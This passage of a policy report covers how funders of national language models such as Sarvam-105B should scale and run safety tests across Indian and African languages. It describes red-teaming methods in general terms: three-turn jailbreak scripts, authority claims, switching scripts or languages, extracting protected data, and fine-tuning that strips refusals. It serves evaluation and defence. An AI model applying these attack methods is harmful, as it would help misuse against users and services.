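Both figures appear to still be in force, but governments and experts have criticised the higher one. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens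 of models would probably pass the threshold within months. No change since then is known.

The EU's 2026 delay to parts of the AI Act applies to AI systems in high-risk uses (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

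The lower figure is less controversial but does little to distinguish between the models a funder is likely to see. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above that figure. A funder that uses either figure should review it every year.

One practical advantage of compute is that a funder can estimate it before training starts. EU providers have to estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A funder that allocates processor time can make the same estimate from its own records and set the level of testing before it releases any of that time.

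### When the developer starts from someone else's model

Compute is a poor guide to the safety of adapted models, which are common in national programmes. Under the Commission's guidance, an organisation that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If it trains the whole model further, compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so it would need more than a third as many tokens as the original training used. For Sarvam-105B, that means more than 4 trillion tokens. A contractor that taught it pension rules with 10 billion tokens would use less than 0.1% of the original compute, so it would not become a provider.

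Even above the one-third line, the duties are light. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), they cover only the modification, and the Commission describes them as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, as may be the case with Kazakhstan's AlemLLM because its base is reportedly proprietary, it uses a fixed figure instead. For an original with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²⁵, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

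The rule is a sensible way to decide who has to write documents, but it is a poor guide to safety, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals long before it uses a third of the original compute. Attacks succeeded far more often against the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama than against Meta's own version. A funder setting its own thresholds should add the base model's compute to the adaptation's and require new tests after any fine-tuning.

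### Measured capability

A funder could instead base the amount of testing on what the model can do. Similarly, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The funder would have the developer run standard tests near the end of training, then require dangerous-capability tests of any model that scored above a stated level.

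Officials would have to choose the tests carefully, because a single result could mislead them about how capable a model is. Sarvam-105B scored 45.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, well below the 68.1 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Sarvam-105B scored 49.5 and o4-mini only 28.3.

A capability trigger, which requires tests only for capable models, can exempt the models most likely to make ordinary mistakes in public services. A weak model is less useful to a hacker but more likely to give a pensioner the wrong deadline.

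A model that Sarvam announced in July 2026 could meet both the compute and the capability triggers. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company was training a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch. Sarvam wanted it to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and expected it within six months, by about the end of January 2027. Its compute depends on how many parameters are active and how much text Sarvam trains it on, and the announcement gave neither. The table shows the compute under some plausible assumptions.

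| Assumed active parameters | Assumed training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 12 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| 98 billion (the same fraction as Sarvam-105B) | 12 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71% |
| 98 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 118% |

The model could therefore end up on either side of the European threshold. Its purpose is a better reason for strict testing than its size. Before a developer releases the weights of a model designed to be good at cybersecurity, somebody should test how much it would help an attacker. The IndiaAI Mission can require those tests now if it supports the training.

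The Commission does not accept safeguards, existing or planned, as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. It counts them as ways of reducing the risk, but the developer must still assess that risk. A funder should adopt the same rule, even if a developer such as Sarvam promises to build in safeguards, because the funder cannot know whether a safeguard works until someone has tested it.

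### Open or closed release

A model needs more testing before an open release, partly because anyone who downloads the weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. A closed model is easier to correct, but its developer can also change it after the test.

Sarvam did this in November 2026, when it released Sarvam-105B-1711 and began running its existing sarvam-105b service on the new weights. Sarvam told customers on its technical page, "No code changes needed". A ministry using the service that had tested the old version would then be running one it had never tested, perhaps without noticing. A ministry that had downloaded the old weights would have kept the tested version until it chose to switch. EU guidance also would not require a fresh start, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions as stages in the same model's life.

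The release trigger also does not depend on how many people rely on a model's answers. Researchers might download an open model thousands of times without using it for anything important, while a closed model answers questions on a national helpline.

### Use in public services

Over a billion people use Aadhaar, India's identity number, to prove who they are. In March 2025 the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues it, signed an agreement with Sarvam for an AI system that talks to residents. The government's announcement, PIB's *UIDAI partners with indigenous GenAI Company Sarvam AI* (2025), says the system would work in ten languages. It would ask people by voice about their enrolment or update, including whether anyone had overcharged them, and warn them of suspicious attempts to use their identity. Sarvam AI's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians*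 adds that pensioners use it to submit proof that they are alive, and people over 70 use it to verify their age. The company says the system has served 4 crore (40 million) residents.

An official who considered only compute, capability and release would find little reason to test this system strictly. The agreement came a year before Sarvam-105B, and neither account names the model behind the service, so an outsider cannot estimate its compute. The model does not need exceptional ability to talk a pensioner through a form. It runs on UIDAI's own servers with no outside connection, so it is about as closed as a model can be.

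But the harm from a mistake does not depend on compute. If the system misunderstands a pensioner's Odia and her proof of life does not go through, her payments may stop. If it misses a suspicious request, a fraudster may use someone else's identity, and if it raises too many false alarms, people will learn to ignore them. A mistake that affected one in a thousand of the 4 crore residents would affect 40,000 people. All of this could happen without anyone attacking the system. UIDAI therefore needs strict tests of every task in every language, whether the model has 2 billion parameters or a trillion.

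Keeping the system offline protects personal data, but its answers can still be wrong. It also means that outside testers need UIDAI's permission to access the system.

Sarvam's staff worked on the system as volunteers, under a UIDAI policy for collaborating with industry, and UIDAI owns the result. A rule that required tests only under grants and purchase contracts might therefore not have covered it. The duty should apply whenever a public body starts a service, regardless of how it obtained the model. The agreement was for one year, with a possible second, so the decision to extend it was another good opportunity to ask for test results.

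The way a model is used is the best guide to how much testing it needs for ordinary mistakes. But a rule based on use in public services would miss criminal use of published weights, and the developer cannot know who will use those weights. The rule would also cover trivial uses, such as a chatbot that gives library opening hours. A more precise criterion is whether a wrong answer could make someone lose money, harm their health or deprive them of legal rights.

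### Whether weaker models add severe risk

Developers of national models can reasonably object that testing their models for dangerous capabilities is a waste. Someone planning a cyberattack will use the best model available, so a weaker one makes no difference. For any harmful task, a new model gives an attacker added help only to the extent that it outperforms the best model they could already use.

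For software, Sarvam's own comparisons support this objection, since an attacker who wanted help with code would have gained little from Sarvam-105B. The model scored 45.0 on SWE-bench Verified, below the 50.6 of GPT-OSS-120B and the 57.6 of GLM-4.5-Air, two models of similar size that anyone could already download. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from May 2025, also scored 57.6.

The results also show roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open-weight score in Sarvam's SWE-bench comparisons was about ten points below o4-mini's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the gap was only three points (11.2 for Sarvam-105B and 14.3 for o4-mini). But Sarvam described the larger models in this comparison as a previous generation, so Sarvam trails the best models of late 2026 by much more. It places its November version in the "Flash-Lite"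 class with other companies' cheap, lightweight models. A comparison posted on X gives that version an average of 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A model that is behind in general may still be competitive at some harmful tasks. Phone fraud in Telugu, for example, requires fluent Telugu and some knowledge of how Indian banks and identity checks work, and national programmes try to give their models those abilities. In Sarvam's tests, Sarvam-105B won 90 per cent of its comparisons with other models in Indian languages. It may be one of the best tools available for that kind of fraud, even though it is a poor choice for writing malicious code.

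The comparison also has to be with models that are equally easy to misuse. A company that runs a stronger model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this once a criminal has downloaded a model's weights, so an open-weight national model could add risk even if a better closed model exists. It should be compared with the best model already available for download. A weaker model may also refuse less often and still be capable enough to help with misuse, as several were for the Fable 5 exploit task.

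A funder can take the objection seriously without exempting any model from testing. It can have the developer run a small set of severe-harm tasks, some in local languages, on both the national model and the best downloadable one. If the national model does better on any task, the funder should ask for full tests in that area. Otherwise, the funder can stop there. The result will change over time, so Sarvam's trillion-parameter model would need a new comparison whatever Sarvam-105B had scored.

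### Whether state backing should raise the duty

Public funding gives a government the means to impose a testing duty. Whether it also justifies a stricter duty is harder to settle.

One argument for testing government-funded models more strictly is that taxpayers have to fund them, and many then have to use them. Someone who dislikes a bank's chatbot can switch banks, but only the Indian government issues Aadhaar numbers. People also have good reason to trust answers from an official phone number, so they are less likely to check them. A wrong answer about a pension can therefore do more damage if it comes from a government model than from a general chatbot.

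The state may also be a poor judge of a model it has promoted. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government backgrounder, calls the company "a critical pillar of India’s domestic AI ambitions" and reports praise from Amit Shah, a cabinet minister, at India's AI summit. UIDAI, which uses Sarvam's technology, comes under the same ministry as the IndiaAI Mission. An official in that ministry who found the model unsafe would embarrass colleagues and ministers.

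A discount on processors is public support, though Sarvam could answer that the support is modest. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder, said in November that about 20 start-ups had received a 40 per cent discount, and that the government paid the cloud providers, not Sarvam.

A better argument against a higher duty is that stronger foreign models are already on sale in India, and no one has to test them in Indian languages first. Sarvam itself offers several open-weight models from other developers, running on processors it obtained without government help. If the duty applied only to models with state backing, Sarvam could sell an untested foreign model while its own was still being tested.

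The cost would also fall on the weaker competitor. In *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, Dhruvaraj (2026) describes a market already crowded with global companies. Sarvam competes partly on price. In July it charged $0.80 per million tokens, compared with $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. A test costs about the same however many customers a company has, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income.

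The last and most convincing objection is that the risk comes mostly from how people use a model. Wrong medical advice does the same harm whether the model is Indian or American. The strictness of a public service's tests should therefore depend on how people use the service. The ministry that runs it should require the same tests of any model it uses, whether Sarvam's, Llama or another. This also removes most of the unfairness to local developers, because a foreign company would have to pass the same tests to win the ministry's business.

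State backing still justifies two additional duties. The developer should publish its test results, since the public paid for the model, and someone outside the government should check them, since the government wants the model to succeed. State backing also justifies some testing of models that no public service uses yet, even where the law would not require a private developer to do any. This would put a small burden on the funded developer but not on its foreign competitors. The funder should keep these tests short enough that the subsidy, which those competitors did not get, is fair compensation.

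### Three levels of testing

No single trigger is a sufficient guide, so each model should be tested at the highest level that any trigger indicates. In the table, compute includes the compute used to train the base model, and each level adds tests to those in the level before it.

| Level | Models it covers | Minimum tests | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research release | Models for named researchers only, and open-weight models below 10²³ operations that nobody offers as a product | Plain harmful requests and a short set of jailbreaks, in English and the main local languages; a check that the model understands them; the same tests on the base model, if there is one | Sarvam's 7-billion-parameter model is below 10²³, but Sarvam offers it to banks and government, so it belongs at the next level |
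| General public release | All other open-weight models, public chatbots and paid online access | Tests in every language the developer advertises; red-teaming by native speakers; local forms of bias; over-refusal; a short comparison with the best downloadable model on severe-harm tasks | Sarvam-105B-1711 kept its old service name but has new weights, so Sarvam should repeat the tests |
| Public service or high capability | Services where a wrong answer could cost someone money, health or legal rights; models above 10²⁵ operations, intended for cybersecurity or similarly sensitive work, or ahead of the best downloadable model on a severe-harm task | For a service: outside tests of each task in each language, including factual accuracy and transfer to a human. For high capability: full dangerous-capability tests, with the safeguards removed if the weights will be public | A library chatbot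 stays at the level above; an office assistant that drafts benefit decisions belongs here, even if only officials use it |

The highest level has two sets of tests because a model can qualify in two ways. UIDAI does not need to test whether its voice system could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the underlying model is also highly capable. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model would need the dangerous-capability tests even if no ministry used it.

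One model can also need testing at two levels. Sarvam-105B belongs at the middle level as a public release, and Sarvam should run those tests once for everyone. If a health ministry then builds a helpline on it, the helpline belongs at the highest level, and the ministry has to test it. The same would apply if a ministry adopted a research model that its developers never meant for the public.

The right level will remain uncertain in some cases, especially when a developer does not know how people will use its model. If the weights will be public, the funder should choose the stricter level from the start. For a closed service, the funder can start at the lower level and add tests as the number of users grows, provided the developer has to report new uses and new versions.

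## Carrying out the tests in local languages

Once a funder knows which level of testing a model needs, someone has to write the questions, put them to the model in each language and score the answers. An Indian funder could begin with *Inspect India Evals*, published in July 2026 under the electronics ministry's name. It consists of free software, six sets of questions and a pilot on five open-weight models, including Sarvam-M. The question sets are a useful template, but the pilot was too small to show whether any of the models is safe.

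The test suite's official standing is unclear. The ministry is the only named author, and the code is in a GitHub account, MetaFazer, with no obvious connection to the government. An auditor should ask the ministry who wrote the tests before treating a score as an official standard. The software runs on Inspect, the free testing platform of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its makers prepared it for submission to the institute's registry. Acceptance would not amount to British endorsement, because UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* is a collection of tests written by outside contributors.

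The table describes the six modules. DPI stands for digital public infrastructure, meaning India's national systems for identity, payments and translation.

| Module | What it tests | Languages | Pilot scores of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 29 subjects | English and 15 Indian languages | 26% to 81% |
| BharatBBQ | Stereotypes about caste, religion, gender, region and other identities | Not stated | 40% to 100% |
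| DPI Safety | Wrongful help and over-refusal | Not stated | 20% to 100% |
| Multilingual Safety | Refusal of plainly harmful requests | English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali | 100% for all five |
| Jailbreak Resistance | Refusal during attacks that last three turns | English and six Indian languages | 40% to 80% |
| Cultural Knowledge | Open questions on the constitution, history, health, farming and state government | Not stated | 10% to 60% |

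### Listing local harms

Borrowing an existing list of harms is the quickest way to get one, but the list may omit harms that matter locally. BBQ, the American test of social bias, covers nine categories, and using it would let a funder compare its results with other countries'. It doesn't cover caste, however, so a model could pass it and still produce text that insults a large part of the Indian population.

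The alternative is to ask people who know the country. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did this in 2024 for a red-teaming exercise it ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two online workshops for specialists in language, sociology and culture from nine Asia-Pacific countries. The organisers asked each participant for at least ten examples of bias, and the participants then voted on the categories that mattered most in their countries. The Indian group put caste first, followed by religion and gender. The Vietnamese group chose geography, gender and age, and explained that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against young people. The South Korean group added physical appearance.

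A workshop like this costs little, but half a dozen people cannot represent a country, and the tests will not reveal failures in a category that none of them mentions. A ministry can check the list against complaints to its existing helplines and police reports of fraud. Researchers at AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras, are also starting from local crime and everyday needs. According to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), they are concerned with scams that use India's payment system and one-time passwords, and whether models can answer questions about licences and government schemes. Their test suite was still in preparation in June.

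BharatBBQ adapts BBQ to India and keeps its mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question might follow a passage that mentions a high-caste person and a low-caste person without indicating who is more able, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The religion questions cover seven communities. Some files combine two identities, such as gender and religion, because stereotypes about Muslim women are not simply the sum of stereotypes about Muslims and stereotypes about women.

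The bias score is a net figure, so errors that go against a stereotype cancel out errors that follow it. A model that made 20 errors of each kind would score zero, the same as a model that made none. A funder should therefore ask for both counts, separately for caste and religion. It should also check the question files, because the paper's two lists of bias categories differ. For example, only one list includes linguistic group and tribal community.

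The DPI module is the closest to what a public service needs. It covers Aadhaar, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI, India's instant payment system), the government's translation platform Bhashini, and digital lending. Each question has labels for its risk and for whether the model should answer or refuse. A model should explain how to enrol for Aadhaar or register for UPI, but refuse to help someone forge an identity document or write a phishing message. A model that refused everything would score poorly on this module but get full marks on the Multilingual Safety module.

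The pilot uses one score for two kinds of error, helping fraudsters and refusing honest users. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, handled one DPI question in five correctly, but the score does not show how many of its errors were of each kind. The two errors need opposite fixes, so a funder should require a separate rate for each.

### Choosing languages and scripts

India's constitution lists 22 languages, and people in Africa speak more than 2,000. Azime and colleagues worked out which African languages to include first in safety benchmarks. They started with the 57 in FLORES-200, a standard translation test, and added Nigerian Pidgin because so many people speak it. They ranked these 58 languages by how much text FineWeb2 has in each, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether any country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. The first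 three columns of the table below show their result, and the last is a suggestion for how a funder could use it.

| Readiness | Number | Examples | A practical way to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu | Translate a shared set of prompts, have native speakers correct it, and add local prompts |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Tswana | Do the same, with human translators throughout |
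| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Lingala, Kikuyu | Have native speakers write a shorter set and score every answer |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta | Check first whether the model understands simple questions |

This ranking reflects how easy it is to test in each language, not how much risk its speakers face. Swahili is in the top group, yet almost every attack in Swahili succeeded against Qwen3 8B. Wolof is two groups lower, but a ministry in Senegal that opens a Wolof health line cannot wait for more Wolof text to appear online before testing it. For a public service, the funder should require tests in every language the service offers and use the groups only to choose the test method. For a general release, the funder can also use the groups to decide which languages to test first.

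The groups are approximate as well. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o often failed to reply in Sotho when prompted in it, although both Northern and Southern Sotho are in the top group. The AI policy criterion is also questionable, since a government can publish a strategy without having anyone available to check answers in Tswana. The reply check is worth copying. A tester can run it in an afternoon with language identification software, and a model that keeps switching to English when prompted in another language is not ready for a safety test in that language.

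Script matters too, because many Indians type their languages in Latin letters. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's IndicJR test used adversarial prompts written in each language's own script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of the two. When the models had to answer in a fixed format, they complied with 76 per cent of the prompts in the native script, 42 per cent in Latin letters and 49 per cent in the mixture. Testing in only one script would have missed this difference in behaviour, but most of the underlying tasks were harmless, so the figures do not show how dangerous each version is.

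Some people also speak varieties that official lists leave out. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) included Singlish, Singapore's everyday variety of English, alongside Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A ministry with a helpline can check a sample of messages, with names and numbers removed, to see which mixtures of languages its users write in. Darshini Ramiah of IMDA told GovInsider that safeguards that look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users change language or script, or use slang (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*).

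### Writing or translating the prompts

Translating one set of prompts into every language lets a tester compare the languages directly. If a model refuses a request in Hindi and grants the same request in Tamil, the language is the likely reason. The Multilingual Safety module does this with 50 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, communal violence and financial fraud, in English and four Indian languages. That should make 250 prompts, although the paper later gives a total of 200.

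Machine translation is worst in the languages with the least data. Azime and colleagues point out that developers usually begin safety work with translated data, so faults can go unnoticed where translation is poor. When a garbled translation of a request gets a confused reply, the tester may record that reply as safe.

A second Singapore exercise, in January 2026, dealt with this by adding a human check. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) explains that the organisers machine-translated the test material, and institutes in the participating countries then reviewed it. The people who would attack the systems did not see this work, so they had no advance knowledge of the tests.

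Native speakers who write prompts from scratch can test for harms that no English list contains. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, a Thai team gave a model a Thai idiom about older women along with a false and insulting explanation of it. The model repeated the explanation instead of correcting it. But native prompts differ between languages, which makes the results hard to compare. If a model fails on 5 per cent of the Hindi prompts and 10 per cent of the Tamil ones, the Tamil prompts may just be harder.

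A funder should ask for both shared prompts, which are translated from English, and native prompts, which are written in the local language. It could require, for example, 200 shared and 100 native prompts for each language and harm category, with results reported separately for the two sets. A second speaker can translate the shared prompts back into English without seeing the originals, which exposes most changes of meaning. Testers should also record whether the model understood each prompt and leave out the ones it did not, so if it did not understand 60 of 300 prompts, the results would cover only 240.

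### How many prompts are enough

All five models in the pilot refused every request in the Multilingual Safety module, but the pilot used only five samples per task. Each perfect score therefore means five refusals, or at most one in each of the module's five languages.

Five refusals prove very little about how often a model refuses harmful requests. If a model has a 55 per cent chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, it has about a 5 per cent chance of refusing five in a row. Five refusals out of five are therefore compatible with a true refusal rate as low as about 55 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). Sarvam-M's perfect score here does not contradict the test with persuasive attacks, in which the model gave harmful answers about 70 per cent of the time, because the requests were different and five are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

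The same reasoning gives the number of prompts a funder needs. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, n is 299, or about 300.

| Prompts per language, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result | Prompts for 22 languages |
|---|---|---|
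| 5 | 45% | 110 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,100 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,320 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 66,000 |

India would therefore need 6,600 prompts for each harm category, or about 300 per language, to show a failure rate below 1 per cent in all 22 languages. A single failure in one language would raise the number needed for that language to about 470. *Inspect India Evals* has just over 825 items across its six modules. It recommends at least 50 samples per task, which would be much better than five but could still miss a failure rate of more than 5 per cent.

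Catching a bad model takes far fewer prompts than proving that a good one is safe. A model that fails 10 per cent of the time has only a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through 60 prompts without a failure. A funder can start with 60 prompts per language in each category, send back any model that fails too often, and pay for the other 240 only if the model does well. Since many national models have failed far more than 10 per cent of the time under attack, the short test will often be enough to stop a release.

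These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but ten rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to ten. Answers also vary by chance. Testers in the 2026 Singapore exercise found that identical prompts extracted protected data on some runs but not others. Testers should therefore run each prompt several times, and a cautious tester would count it as a failure if any run fails. Running 60 prompts five times each still tests only 60 different prompts.

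### Comparing models on a small sample

The pilot compared the best and worst models on five of the six tasks using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. Only the DPI comparison had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.048. On that task, Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M each got five out of five, and DeepSeek-R1 got one.

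Even this result is weak. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance, and the standard correction for five comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.01. The p-value for cultural knowledge is also wrong, though correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. Three correct answers against none gives 0.167, not the published 0.222. The paper does call its results "indicative, not definitive".

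Llama 3.1 8B got none of its English exam questions right but 60 per cent of its Gujarati ones, even though Meta trained it mostly on English. Either the sample was too small to rule out luck or the scoring went wrong.

The headline figure is also unreliable. The abstract gives both Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B a score of 80 per cent on the India Fairness Index, but the results table gives Gemma 83.1 per cent and Sarvam-M 76.6. The table's figures match the index's formula, which averages the scores for exam questions, bias, refusal and DPI. Each task has five questions, so one bias question changes the index by five points. Sarvam-M got two bias questions wrong and lost ten points, more than the 6.5-point gap between it and Gemma.

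The index also mixes knowledge with safety and leaves out jailbreak resistance. DeepSeek-R1 came third with 65.2 per cent because it did very well on the exam questions, despite making four DPI errors out of five. A funder should set a pass mark for each module and harm category instead of using the index.

### Single messages and longer conversations

Single-message tests are easy to repeat and to run in many languages. Conversations take longer but are closer to how a determined user behaves. In some conversations in the Jailbreak Resistance module, the attacker sets up a fictional situation in the first turn, makes the request more harmful in the second and tries to get the answer in the third. Others use claims of authority or repeated pressure. Gemma and Sarvam-M refused in four out of five cases, and DeepSeek-R1 refused in two.

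The module scripts all three messages in advance so that every model faces the same attack. But the second message may not make sense after an unexpected reply, and the model may then appear safe only because the conversation stopped making sense. Human red-teamers can adapt, but no two of them run the same test. It makes sense to use scripts in every language and add human red-teamers in the languages with the most users or the worst script results. Some conversations should also switch language halfway through, which the module does not allow.

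In Singapore's 2024 exercise, 54 people tested four models in person: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and Singapore's own SEA-LION. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users, not attackers. These participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained reviewers agreed in 1,335 cases. Another 308 people took part online and flagged 3,104 responses, of which reviewers accepted 1,887.

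Reviewers in the in-person exercise accepted 49.2 per cent of the English responses that participants had flagged as biased and 67.2 per cent of those in regional languages. These percentages do not measure how often the models' answers were biased overall. IMDA concludes that the models did markedly worse in the regional languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi, but acknowledges that participants' fluency may have influenced this result. Participants also gave each model different prompts, so the results cannot be used to rank SEA-LION against the other three models.

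Questions that sounded complimentary were particularly effective. Models that might not name the poorest city in China named the richest, which a tester looking only for insults would miss.

In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, testers succeeded with a single prompt, partly because the rules gave three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. The organisers wanted short examples that they could turn into a benchmark. A funder should base the rewards on what it needs to know, and reward longer conversations if users will have them with its service.

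In the 2026 exercise, more than 80 experts from 14 countries tested applications rather than bare models. They tried to make each application reveal protected data, in English and in a regional language. IMDA grouped the attacks into four types, and three of them succeeded more often in the regional languages. The widest gap was 22 per cent in English against 53 per cent in the regional languages. The fourth type succeeded more often in English, at 38 per cent against 26 per cent. Vietnamese participants also found that a strategy that worked well against their own applications did not produce comparable results on others, such as the Malay ones, so a good result in one regional language is poor evidence of safety in neighbouring languages.

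### Scoring the answers

Searching for set words or phrases is the cheapest way to score answers, and it gives the same result every time. But it works only if testers know how models phrase their answers in each language. In the exam module, more than 40 per cent of the Indian-language answers from reasoning and conversational models such as Sarvam-M put the chosen letter inside a longer phrase. Without extra code to find the letter, the software would have marked correct answers as wrong.

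When a word search cannot grade an answer, *Inspect India Evals* passes it to an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output. An AI judge can read thousands of answers in a day. The judge is Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on the tester's own machine and needs no paid service, but it is a poor choice for Indian languages. It scored 26 per cent on the exam questions, about what guessing among four options would give, and 20 per cent on cultural knowledge, the subject on which it graded all the models' answers. It was also one of the five models tested, so it graded its own answers.

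A judge has to understand an answer to tell whether it is harmful. Azime and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B answered 93 per cent of reading-test questions correctly in English but only 62 per cent on average in 14 African languages. A judge with that level of comprehension could easily miss a dangerous dose in a Wolof reply. Testers should first give the judge a reading test in each language. If it does badly, they can either give it English translations of the answers, which risks losing the harmful detail, or pay people to read the answers.

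IMDA describes human review as the hardest part of the 2024 exercise. Reviewers struggled to finish in time, and many disliked having to label every answer either harmful or not harmful. In one borderline case, a model suggested cities in Bihar to a Bihari man who was looking for a partner. A participant flagged this as regional bias, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Adding a "borderline" category and working through examples beforehand would make such decisions more consistent.

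### Checking the scores with native speakers

The practical compromise is to have software score every answer and native speakers check a sample, which must include answers that the software marked as safe. Suppose an AI judge marks 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful and 900 as safe. Reviewers read all 100 answers marked as harmful and find that 80 are. They also read 100 of the 900 marked as safe and find five harmful ones, which suggests about 45 among the 900. The best estimate is then 125 harmful answers. If the reviewers had checked only the answers marked as harmful, their estimate would have been 80.

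The percentage of answers on which the judge and reviewers agree can be misleading. If 2 per cent of answers are harmful, a judge that marks every answer as safe agrees with the reviewers 98 per cent of the time but catches none of the harmful answers. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had people check 600 of their software's labels and found a kappa of about 0.68, which most researchers would consider good. But the check covered only 50 answers in each of 12 languages, too few to show whether the software was reliable in a particular language such as Odia.

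Two native speakers should score each answer in the sample without seeing each other's scores or the software's. If they often disagree, the scoring instructions should be revised. If they agree with each other but not with the software, the tester should stop using the software's scores for that language.

### Testing for political slant

A government that pays for a model has an interest in what the model tells people about the government. None of the six modules in *Inspect India Evals* tests for bias in the government's favor, and the Cultural Knowledge module could make such bias worse. Its questions cover Indian history and disputes between states, and the judge checks each answer against a list of facts it must contain. Whoever writes the list decides which account of a disputed event is correct. If a government ministry writes it, a high score may partly measure agreement with the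 ministry.

UNESCO's guide *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) recommends paired prompts that are identical except for one detail, a method that a tester could adapt. Authors from Humane Intelligence wrote the guide after senior diplomats and UNESCO staff tested models for bias against women and girls. In the guide's example, a teacher asks for an assessment of two pupils with the same marks and habits. The model described David as a capable student with the potential to excel, and Chineme as having potential "if given opportunity to build confidence".

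The names David and Chineme differ in likely origin as well as gender, so the model may have reacted to either, or its answers may have differed by chance. One pair of answers is not enough to tell. The guide warns against condemning a whole system over one biased result. A tester needs many pairs that each differ in only one respect.

For political slant, that one thing is the party. The test could run as follows:

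1. Write at least 100 pairs of questions about the governing party and its main rival, for example asking for a summary of each one's record on rural roads.
2. Put each question in every main language. Where a question names both parties, run it again with the names in the opposite order, since the Singapore organisers suspected that models sometimes just pick the first option.
3. Replace the party names in the answers with neutral labels, and have reviewers of different political sympathies score the tone and note any refusals.
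4. Add factual questions whose documented answers embarrass the government, such as court rulings, audit findings and lost elections.
5. Give the same questions to the base model, if there is one, and to a foreign model.

If the model has no slant, each party should do better in about half the pairs. With 100 pairs and no ties, a split of 61 to 39 or wider would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Comparing the results with those of the base model shows whether the slant came from the local training or was already there.

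Equal treatment is not always accurate, however. If auditors have found fraud in one party's road programme and not in the other's, the two summaries should differ. The factual questions are therefore better evidence than the tone scores. A model that describes the opposition's scandals in detail but refuses to discuss the government's has a fault that balance cannot justify. The tester should report refusals on these questions separately, because a general over-refusal rate could hide them.

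### Fixing and retesting

The scores should show what kind of repair a model needs. A model that helps when it should refuse needs more training examples of refusals, and one that refuses too often needs more examples of legitimate questions with full answers. If native speakers report that a model misunderstood the prompts, it needs more training in the language before safety training will help much. If a model gets facts about a pension rule wrong, correcting a source document may be enough.

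After any change to the model, the developer should repeat the whole test, including the over-refusal questions and the languages and subjects that had no problems. Fixing a model in some languages can make it worse in another, as happened with Qwen3 8B in Javanese.

The retest needs both old and new prompts. The old ones show whether the developer fixed the faults that testers found. But the developer may have trained on those prompts, so only new ones can show whether the model has improved more generally. The questions in *Inspect India Evals* are public, so developers can easily use them for their own checks, but they are unsuitable as the final test. The funder should have a second set of prompts written at the start and keep it from the developer.

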